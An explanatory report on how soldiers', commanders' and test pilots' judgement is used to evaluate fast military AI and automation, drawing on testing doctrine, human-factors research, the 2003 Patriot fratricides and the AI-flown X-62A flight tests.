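# Using the judgement of soldiers and commanders to evaluate military AI that works faster than they can

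## How expert judgement enters the testing of military AI, and what speed and scale do to it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in images, propose targets, draft plans, fly aircraft and advise commanders. They have long relied on trained people to judge whether a new machine is fit for use. For example, a pilot flies a new aircraft and reports what is wrong with it. This method depends on the person being able to follow what the machine is doing. People often cannot follow AI software because it works too quickly or produces more output than anyone can read.

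Expert judgement here comes from operators, the trained people who use or supervise a system, and from commanders, who set its task and answer for the result. Their judgement becomes expert input when someone uses it to design, test, correct or approve the system. The usual alternative is an automated metric, a score that a computer calculates without a person judging each output. Examples are speed, hit rate and the share of plans that pass a rule check.

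### From the developer to the field

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) has traditionally done this. First, in developmental testing, engineers check that an aircraft is safe to fly, meets its technical specification and does what the contract promised. Then, in operational testing, typical military users carry out missions under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A system that fails goes back to the engineers, while one that passes is cleared for use, though it may take several more years before the Air Force declares that it can perform all its intended missions.

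Operators can take part in testing before the operational test. Under the US Department of Defense's testing instruction, *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), developmental tests include actual operators who run whole scenarios in a controlled setting, which helps find problems between person and machine early. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to an account of the policy from DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing-technology programme.

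The National Academies committee concluded that this orderly sequence fails for AI. A fielded model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not contain, and when its developers retrain it in response, testers have a different model to evaluate. The Department of Defense's 2025 *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict, a small change of input can alter those outputs, and their inner workings are often opaque. Configurations also change so fast that testers struggle to generalise from one test. The department's 2025 *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (DT&E stands for developmental test and evaluation) extends the point to machines that act without operators, which need repeated evaluation as their abilities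 grow.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing to keep pace with an AI model's development and to continue after the system enters service. Testers must assess the human and the machine together, including usability, response time and workload. The manual does not yet cover generative AI, which produces text, images or plans, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

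A test pilot's verdict on an AI model applies, strictly speaking, only to the version the pilot saw, whereas a verdict on an airframe might hold for years.

### Where the expert comes in

Experts can contribute before a run, during it or after it, and they can supply the standard against which testers compare the machine.

Before a test run, operators and commanders decide what the system is for. They write requirements and scenarios, set limits on where and when it may act, and state the commander's intent, which is a few sentences on what an operation must achieve and why. Subordinates work out the details from this statement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support system, which is software that recommends options but leaves the formal power to decide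 with a person.

A directive that the US Department of Defense reissued in 2023 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Arms Control Association observed that the revised text, like the original, does not explain what levels are appropriate. Whoever writes the limits for a particular weapon therefore decides what the phrase means for that weapon. There is a similar gap in Australia. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, has published five draft procedures on algorithmic targeting for units to work from, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

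During a run, the expert supervises. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. Both arrangements can produce better results than working by hand. In the experiment behind *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants identified targets together with software agents at several levels of autonomy. They did significantly worse in the fully manual condition than when the agents needed their consent, and also worse than when the agents acted unless vetoed by a participant.

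After a run, experts can rate outputs, watch a replay in slow motion, or ask the operators in a debriefing why they accepted one recommendation and overrode another. At this stage, experts have the best chance of explaining a failure as well as spotting it.

To set a standard, testers can give people and the machine the same task and compare the answers, or compare the times, as the US Air Force has done with its air battle managers. The National Academies committee describes a variant from the car industry that takes little effort. Some self-driving systems record data selectively, when the driver and the AI disagree. The driver's ordinary driving provides the standard, and engineers get a short list of moments worth studying.

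Only the expert who supervises during a run has to keep up with the machine. Officers can debate requirements for months, and a debriefing can last longer than the mission. Experts whose performance serves as the baseline for the machine can also work at their normal speed, because if testers are comparing times, they want to know how long people actually take.

### How long a person takes

An operator who steps in must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, timed that sequence as a whole. In their study, 204 students at an Australian university managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. Half of them had software that highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the rest to the student.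 The other half's software found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

Participants with the more automated version were 12.1 seconds slower to step in on the six missed conflicts, which were not highlighted for either group. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile sideways separation that the simulation required. The slower group was presumably delayed because they had mostly been watching software judge pairs of aircraft, while the other group had been judging the pairs themselves.

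The figure is the gap between two groups, so it does not measure the time a person needs from first notice to action. The groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they caught, and the group with less automation raised more false alarms. In that group, each point of workload above a person's own average, on a ten-point scale, was associated with a response 5.76 seconds slower and a lower chance of catching the conflict.

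An experiment closer to combat supports the same conclusion. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants always did the tracking and monitoring tasks by hand, and only the automation of targeting varied. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the participant released the weapon. Participants who released the weapon themselves responded faster on the monitoring task. Giving up the release decision seems to have made participants somewhat less attentive to their other tasks.

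### What automation does to the person watching it

These results fit a pattern that researchers call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis (a pooling of separate experiments) by Onnasch and three co-authors. It covered 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The degree rises when the machine takes over more of a given stage of work or moves on to a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

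For each study, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For routine work the average was +0.51, so people tended to perform better with more automation. When the automation failed and people had to take over, the average was −0.34, so they tended to perform worse. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next, also tended to decline as automation increased (−0.29).

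The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six studies that covered this change, the averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery, although the second figure appears to rest on just two experiments. Military software makes the same change when it goes from marking vehicles on a map to recommending which one to strike.

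Most of the participants were students, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the analysis lacked real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the claim on experts in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). In a separate response, they also doubted whether the ranking method could support any conclusions about performance.

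Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation had not tested recovery from a failure of automation, because a valve in the plant failed while the software that assisted the operators kept working. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted those ratings because the performance measures showed no such effect. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight, since they addressed the research question most directly. They concluded that the matter was still open for complex work, which seems fair.

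MITRE's *Lessons Lost* adds older contrary evidence from a 1977 experiment in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. They detected failures faster on an axis the autopilot controlled than on one they flew themselves, and they missed failures only on an axis under manual control. A pilot who is steering may have less attention left for checking.

So nobody can predict from this literature how a particular missile crew or targeting staff will cope when its software goes wrong. Testers have to find out by making the automation fail during tests with the people who will use it, because a test in which everything works measures only the side of the trade-off that favours automation.

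An operator may miss such a failure for several reasons. Supervisors need a working mental model, meaning an understanding of what the system does and where it is likely to go wrong. They also need situation awareness at that moment. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Supervisors need the authority to stop the machine themselves, because someone who must ask permission is not really supervising it. They also need enough time for the intervention to have an effect.

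Training mostly improves operators' mental model of the AI. CSET recommends formal examinations for operators who take part in lethal operations and regular recertification of units that use decision-support systems. But each retraining of the AI can leave the operators' mental model slightly out of date, so a qualification earned on last year's version is weaker evidence that they understand the current one.

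### Too fast, or too many

People tend to confuse the limits of speed and scale. The limit of speed applies when there is too little time for one decision. A crew with an incoming missile on its screen may have seconds, and a hundred more officers would not help. It helps if people have already used their judgement to set the conditions under which the system may fire.

Scale becomes a limit when people have time to make any one decision carefully but not all of them. Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets a day and a careful check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A unit with only three checkers would have less than a minute and a half for each nomination. More staff or fewer nominations would solve the problem.

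A human in the loop offers weak protection at that pace. The system still waits for a person's approval and logs it, but the person has strong reason to accept the machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and a tester who only counts approvals will not detect it. CSET warns that this bias may be especially dangerous under stress, and that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can make it worse by presenting false information confidently and inventing justifications for it.

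Scale also limits judgements made without time pressure. Experts who rate outputs after a run can spend as long as they like on each one, but they can rate only a sample, and the value of their ratings depends on how well that sample represents the rest.

### Numbers and impressions

Despite these limits, testers have a reason to keep using expert judgement rather than rely on automated metrics, which cope with any speed and volume. Technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2025). A planning program could pass every rule check with a plan that captures a hill but ignores the commander's reason for wanting it. An experienced officer would probably see that at once. The officer can also object if the testers are scoring the wrong thing, which the scores alone cannot show.

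The standard example is the Vietnam War. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, retells it as a warning about AI in planning. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had brought quantitative management from the Ford Motor Company. Captured ground meant little in Vietnam, so the count of enemy dead became the measure of progress. Units exaggerated it to please their superiors. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of the enemy's determination to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, *The War Managers*, in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

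That 2 percent is usually cited in favour of expert judgement, and rightly. But it also shows that judgement is of little use if nobody collects it in time, or if the people who collect it cannot change the metric. The false numbers also came from soldiers in the field, and people who distort a casualty report to suit a superior may also distort their rating of software the superior favours.

Gallitelli describes Christopher Lawrence's defence of quantitative analysis. Lawrence used a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 to argue that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates help to determine how battles turn out. He also gives weight to morale, training and surprise, but analysts have found those factors the hardest to measure.

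Impressions can be unstable. In an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues, people whose trust in the automation had risen were slower to recover when it failed. The 2025 experiment used the same highly automated software, but the effect disappeared. Across both versions of the software in that experiment, people whose trust rose tended to catch more of the conflicts the software missed. If self-reports can shift that much between two groups of students doing similar tasks, a commander's remark that a system "felt reliable" is weak evidence.

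An officer's remark that a system made them uneasy is also hard to audit, unlike a hit rate, which a second team can recompute from the same data. This is a reasonable argument for the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction, which calls for automating testing as much as possible, even for user acceptance and mission effectiveness.

The objection is strongest against poorly recorded opinions. If a rating is recorded with the software version, the scenario, the question the expert answered and the expert's reasons, a later reviewer can compare it with what the system went on to do. If two experts disagree in such records, the criterion may be unclear, and the testers would want to know that before they automated it.

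## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles from the ground. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen after the software reported incoming missiles that did not exist. Testers had recorded errors of this kind before the war, so the case shows that collecting expert judgement does not by itself prevent the errors that experts identify.

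### What the crew could see and stop

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's engagements from a van called the Engagement Control Station. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The software uses the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The crew see the result as a symbol on a screen.

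John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. Semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while automatic mode leaves the operator only on the loop, meaning that Patriot fires unless someone stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode gives them few chances to influence an engagement that is under way.

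Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded air, and its rules worked poorly on ambiguous tracks. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which came in too fast for people to control each step. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the system and kept using automatic mode.

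### The Tornado

In 2003 Patriot batteries defended against ballistic missiles, but they could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that a Patriot crew saw the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

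The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though these would presumably not have helped if the Tornado's IFF had no power.

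The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, according to the inquiry. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure is probably more accurate. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*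 (2004)).

By the British account, then, people did take the decision to fire. They had nothing to set against the symbol on the screen.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before crews fired another missile. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned the launchers to ready.

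On 2 April an apparent ballistic missile showed up on Patriot screens in south-central Iraq. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest account. Riggs, a Texas television journalist who had travelled with the battalion before and during the invasion, relied mostly on unnamed Army sources for this engagement. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. Several batteries and the battalion's command post were tracking the object.

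An officer at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Returning the launchers to ready therefore caused the system to fire. The crew could have opened a data tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the system fired before anyone checked. The interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

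Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and thinks that the interceptor, finding no missile, locked on to the jet with its own seeker. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the jet itself. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a fault that could fit both accounts, in which Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could together generate a false missile track. If that happened here, the fault also produced the agreement between batteries that seemed to confirm the missile.

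An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The dispute is hard to settle now because none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

About 100 miles further south, a second battery had orders to fire on White's flight leader, whose symbol on the display had also changed to a missile. That crew had more time, and according to Riggs, its officers held fire while they examined the flight data, and the pilot survived. This is one incident from anonymous sources, but it suggests that a crew could catch the error if they had time to check the target's speed.

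### What testers and crews already knew

After the shootdowns, Hawley and his colleagues reviewed some 20 years of Patriot assessments and test reports. A series of operational tests had shown well before the war that the software misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later versions, and crew training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Ding quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that operational testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which is the error that destroyed the Tornado.

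The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also wrote that the encrypted IFF system had shown poor performance "seen in many training exercises". This fault was separate from the one in the classification software, but the two were linked, since a working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the IFF system.

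More warnings came in the months before the invasion. A Patriot battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks, and the Army later admitted in an internal briefing that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about it. In Kuwait, Riggs watched an officer write daily reports on the problem for higher command. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a representative of Raytheon, which makes Patriot. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the command post shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers later said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for crews to practise on. Riggs saw no change in the rules for opening fire.

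Hawley had himself warned the Army's system and training developers in 1992 to be cautious with automatic mode. He also wrote a paper on the human side of automation in air defence, but he "got nowhere". After the war, a technical specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, officials settle the requirements, contractors build to them, and operators give their views near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. His example is an earlier Patriot failure. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in Patriot's computer grew worse the longer it ran. Specialists had written a patch but did not hurry to install it, because they assumed, as any crew could presumably have corrected, that the computer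 was unlikely to run for so long without a restart.

For contrast, Ding describes the software that the US Air Force used to schedule the 2021 Kabul airlift. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single operation. A mistake in a flight schedule is also less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch.

Late feedback can explain why the Army fielded Patriot with its classification errors uncorrected, but not why nobody warned the crews, since a warning required no new software. Hawley's explanation is better: officials tended to dismiss human-performance problems as training issues to deal with later, and then mostly never dealt with them. The Army's test rules treated soldiers' performance as a support matter rather than as part of the system's performance.

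Test teams also relied on questionnaires and interviews. Hawley considers these useful but insufficient, because operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know". A crew that has never seen a false track cannot tell testers whether one would fool them. To find out, testers would have had to show crews false tracks and count how often the crews fired.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

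The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But US units made only 11 engagements in the war, so the two shootdowns were 18 percent of the total. Ding gives 25 percent because he also counts an incident in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that had locked its radar on him, although the battery launched no missile.

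Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles. The board estimated that Patriot radars, with some 60 batteries deployed, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were five million observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would have produced five false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and more than a third of its alarms would have been wrong. Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks. If he was right, a missile symbol with no other evidence to support it was much more likely to be false than real.

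Crews trained to trust the system had these odds backwards. The board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. It recommended more operator control, repairs to the IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better data sharing between air-defence systems. Better data sharing matters at least as much as operator control, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the decision but lacked the information to make it well.

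### Hawley's work with the crews

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, doubts that anyone can do it reliably. Staying alert for hours while nothing happens is mentally tiring. Each quiet day also gives the crew more reason to trust the system and less practice at the skills they will need if it fails. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

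The Army's own investigators criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) recommended long practice on realistic scenarios, with an expert coach who explains why each decision was good or bad. It said the scenarios should include surprises as well as repeats of the 2003 incidents, since the next failure may look different. It also recommended that trainees finish when they reach the required standard rather than when the course ends. It cites estimates that a complex skill takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours to master, which is several years of full-time work.

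The first change after White's death came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field. It withdrew their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask permission. Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at. He supports a high level of automation against mass missile attacks because people could not keep up with them.

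The Army no longer thought two people in a van could manage engagements, so it also wrote new software and tried out a larger command post. Hawley and his team watched a unit train for the operational test of these changes in 2005 and 2006. Soldiers completed the training events without reaching the required performance. In the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the training standard provided. The request to release the software did little to address these problems.

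By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions, and instructors taught crews how to question a classification. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that Army researchers developed for less experienced crew members. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

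### How much carries over to current AI

Patriot's classifier applied rules that engineers had written, whereas many current systems learn from examples, which changes how people find and fix faults. The British inquiry could read the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and object that they were too broad. A neural network may have no such rule to read, so investigators would have to test it to learn how it classifies targets. Patriot's rules also stayed the same until the next software release, so the Army had more time to act on a test finding than it would have with a model that developers often retrain.

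Ding argues that the older cases still apply because military AI is also software and is bought through the same institutions. His point about procurement is reasonable, but two shootdowns with many contributing causes are not enough to estimate how often an AI system will fail.

The crew's difficulties apply more directly to neural networks, because they did not depend on how the software reached its answer. A crew using a neural network in the same van would still have a minute or less to decide, one screen and no independent source of information. A more accurate classifier would produce fewer false alarms, but each one could be harder to catch because the crew would have even less experience of the machine being wrong.

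## Test pilots and the AI-flown X-62A fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses for flight experiments. In 2022 and 2023, AI programs flew it in practice dogfights while test pilots watched from the cockpit. Unlike the Patriot crews, whose reports of false tracks before the Iraq war led to no changes, the X-62A's pilots could tell engineers what was wrong after landing and then fly a corrected version, sometimes within hours.

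### From the simulator to the first dogfights

The aircraft's computers can make it handle like other aircraft, from a Cessna to a Boeing 747. Test pilots have long used it to test unproven flight controls, so it already had a strong safety system before it flew with AI. According to The Air Current, that system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school's commandant at the time, Colonel James Valpiani, told Prince, in *The AI Test Force*, that this lets the school fly immature software that may perform poorly without putting the crew at real risk.

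The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. The following year it held a dogfighting contest between AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps. The best agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, winning all five fights. But Defense News reports that the agents had not yet learned the rules of safe flying, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, a problem that counting wins could not reveal. Developers added the structural limits before the first real flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

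Those flights took place in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says that four developers' agents flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, and that the results differed somewhat from the simulations. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Over two weeks the agents first flew defensively, then attacked, including in nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

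The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and switched between agents to compare them, and they never had to take over. Officials would not say how often the AI won. They said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. The flights support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence about any particular agent. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the pilots in effect flew with many different systems, most of them only briefly.

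### One test cycle

Shield AI, one of the four developers, describes a full cycle in *Autonomy for the World*. The company is reporting its own success, but it includes the limits, the scores and one of the pilots' complaints.

The pilots shaped the agents' training before any agent flew. In The Aviationist's interview *AI Agents in Action* (2024), the company said that current and former fighter pilots divide a mission into tasks and set an objective for each. Engineers use these objectives to build the reward, the score that an agent learns to increase by trial and error. If the pilots leave something out of the objectives, training does not specifically reward the agent for learning it.

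The team also wrote down when a fight had to stop. The agent had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. To qualify for live flight, it was expected to win more than 90 percent of simulated fights when attacking and be destroyed in fewer than 10 percent when defending. Other automated metrics measured how smoothly it controlled the aircraft, how much strain it put on the aircraft and how accurately it fired its gun.

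Agents trained on millions of simulated dogfights a day against opponents that kept improving. Engineers then ran the software on the aircraft's own hardware before allowing it to fly.

During early flights, pilots noticed that the AI was too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. A fighter that closes too fast has little time to aim and may overshoot its target. The pilots recommended a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety at the next tests, but gives no figures. The advice was useful because the pilots specified what to constrain. If they had only said "too aggressive", engineers would have had to guess whether to change the speed, the angle of attack or the moment of firing.

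An agent could meet every benchmark in simulation and still have this fault, because the benchmarks were only as good as the simulator. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Fortune (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until you actually fly.

Engineers could update the agents quickly. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that a second programme, which shared the aircraft in December 2022, updated its agents from flight data and flew them again within hours. Air Combat Evolution's engineers loaded software from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. In one four-week period they changed more than 30,000 lines of code and adjusted up to eight million parameters (the learned numbers inside a neural network) for each agent.

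This speed makes the pilots' advice more useful, but their approval of an agent soon goes out of date, because retraining it to approach another aircraft more gently may also change how it defends itself.

### What pilots judged in the air and on the ground

At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in a little over a second. That is too little time for a safety pilot to step in, so people made the most urgent safety decisions on the ground, by setting the limits that the safety trips applied in flight.

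Kohler says that the pilots did not have to use their safety switch during the dogfights, but safety trips happen automatically, so they could have occurred without it. Since no agent made an error that forced a pilot to step in, the flights did not show whether a pilot would have done so in time.

In the air, pilots chose the agent, started it and compared its flying with what they expected. The harder questions came up in the debriefing. Shield AI's examples include whether the AI made the right decision at the right time, how it coped with an unpredictable opponent and whether pilots could anticipate what it would do.

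Pilots played a larger part in Have Remy, a 2025 project in which an AI flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. The project is named after Remy, the rat who controls a chef's movements in the film *Ratatouille*, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-projects division. The students defined the missile scenario, helped shape the training and guided development in an F-16 simulator, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026).

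Participants described the process to Aerospace America. The company built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real flight conditions would fall within the range. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators. At the last level of simulation, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents were used in about half a dozen live flights in the autumn of 2025. The crew took off, selected an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent flew until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, and then the crew took back control.

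The agents mostly rolled and pulled, or weaved, as the students expected. But Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot, saw some manoeuvres he did not recognise as traditional missile evasion. In one case the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, floating out of his seat. A ground simulator could have shown him the same flight path, but not its effect on the people on board.

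Testers can't easily tell whether a manoeuvre like that is a good tactic that no instructor teaches or a habit that only worked in a simplified simulation. Negative g-forces matter less in an aircraft with nobody inside, though a human wingman would still need to know which way it was about to go. Engineers can use the pilot's surprise to find the few seconds of the recording they should study, but it doesn't show whether the manoeuvre was a good one.

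Have Remy's participants judged the agents by whether behaviour learned in simulation carried over to flight, rather than by how many missiles they avoided, because some of the scenarios were impossible to survive. Wu, Wang and a Lockheed Martin manager all concluded that the behaviour did carry over. Their closeness to the project helped them understand what they saw, but it also meant they were assessing their own work. Pilots who had taken no part in the training would have been more convincing judges.

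### Turning impressions into ratings

Test pilots have long made their impressions comparable by using rating scales in which a few yes/no questions lead to a number. The best known is the Cooper-Harper scale, which rates how well an aircraft handles. The Bedford scale, reproduced in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), works the same way but rates workload, based on how much spare capacity pilots have while they do a task.

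| Question, in order | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Was it possible to complete the task? | 10: the pilot abandoned the task | Go to the next question |
| Was the workload tolerable for the task? | 7 to 9: from very little spare capacity to none | Go to the next question |
| Was the workload satisfactory without reduction? | 4 to 6: too little spare capacity for easy attention to other tasks | 1 to 3: enough spare capacity for all desirable additional tasks |

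Suppose a pilot manages a radar while an AI flies. The pilot finishes the task and finds the workload tolerable but would have preferred less. Those answers limit the rating to 4, 5 or 6. If the pilot could not give additional tasks the attention they deserved, the rating is 5. If a second pilot gives the same flight an 8, the testers know the two disagree about whether the workload was tolerable and can ask why.

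The ratings are ordinal, so they rank levels of workload without measuring the distance between them. A 6 is worse than a 3 but doesn't mean twice as much work, and the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9. Averages depend on those distances, so they can mislead. Suppose three pilots rate the workload with one agent at 2, 2 and 8, and with another at 5, 5 and 5. The averages are 4 and 5, so the first agent looks easier to supervise. If the top three steps of the scale were labelled 14, 15 and 16 instead of 8, 9 and 10, their order and the pilots' judgements would stay the same, but the first agent's average would rise to 6 and it would look harder to supervise than the second.

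The median (middle) rating is 2 for the first agent and 5 for the second under either labelling. The median is safer to use than the average, but it doesn't show that one pilot found the first agent intolerable to work with. Testers would do better to report how many ratings fell into each band and find out what happened on that pilot's flight.

Defense Acquisition Magazine points out that these scales rate the human and the machine together, so the results partly reflect the pilot's skill, alertness and judgement. It found that nobody had yet developed a scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. When the AI is flying, a Bedford rating describes the work of supervising it, so a rating of 2 could mean either that the AI flew well or that the pilot had stopped checking it.

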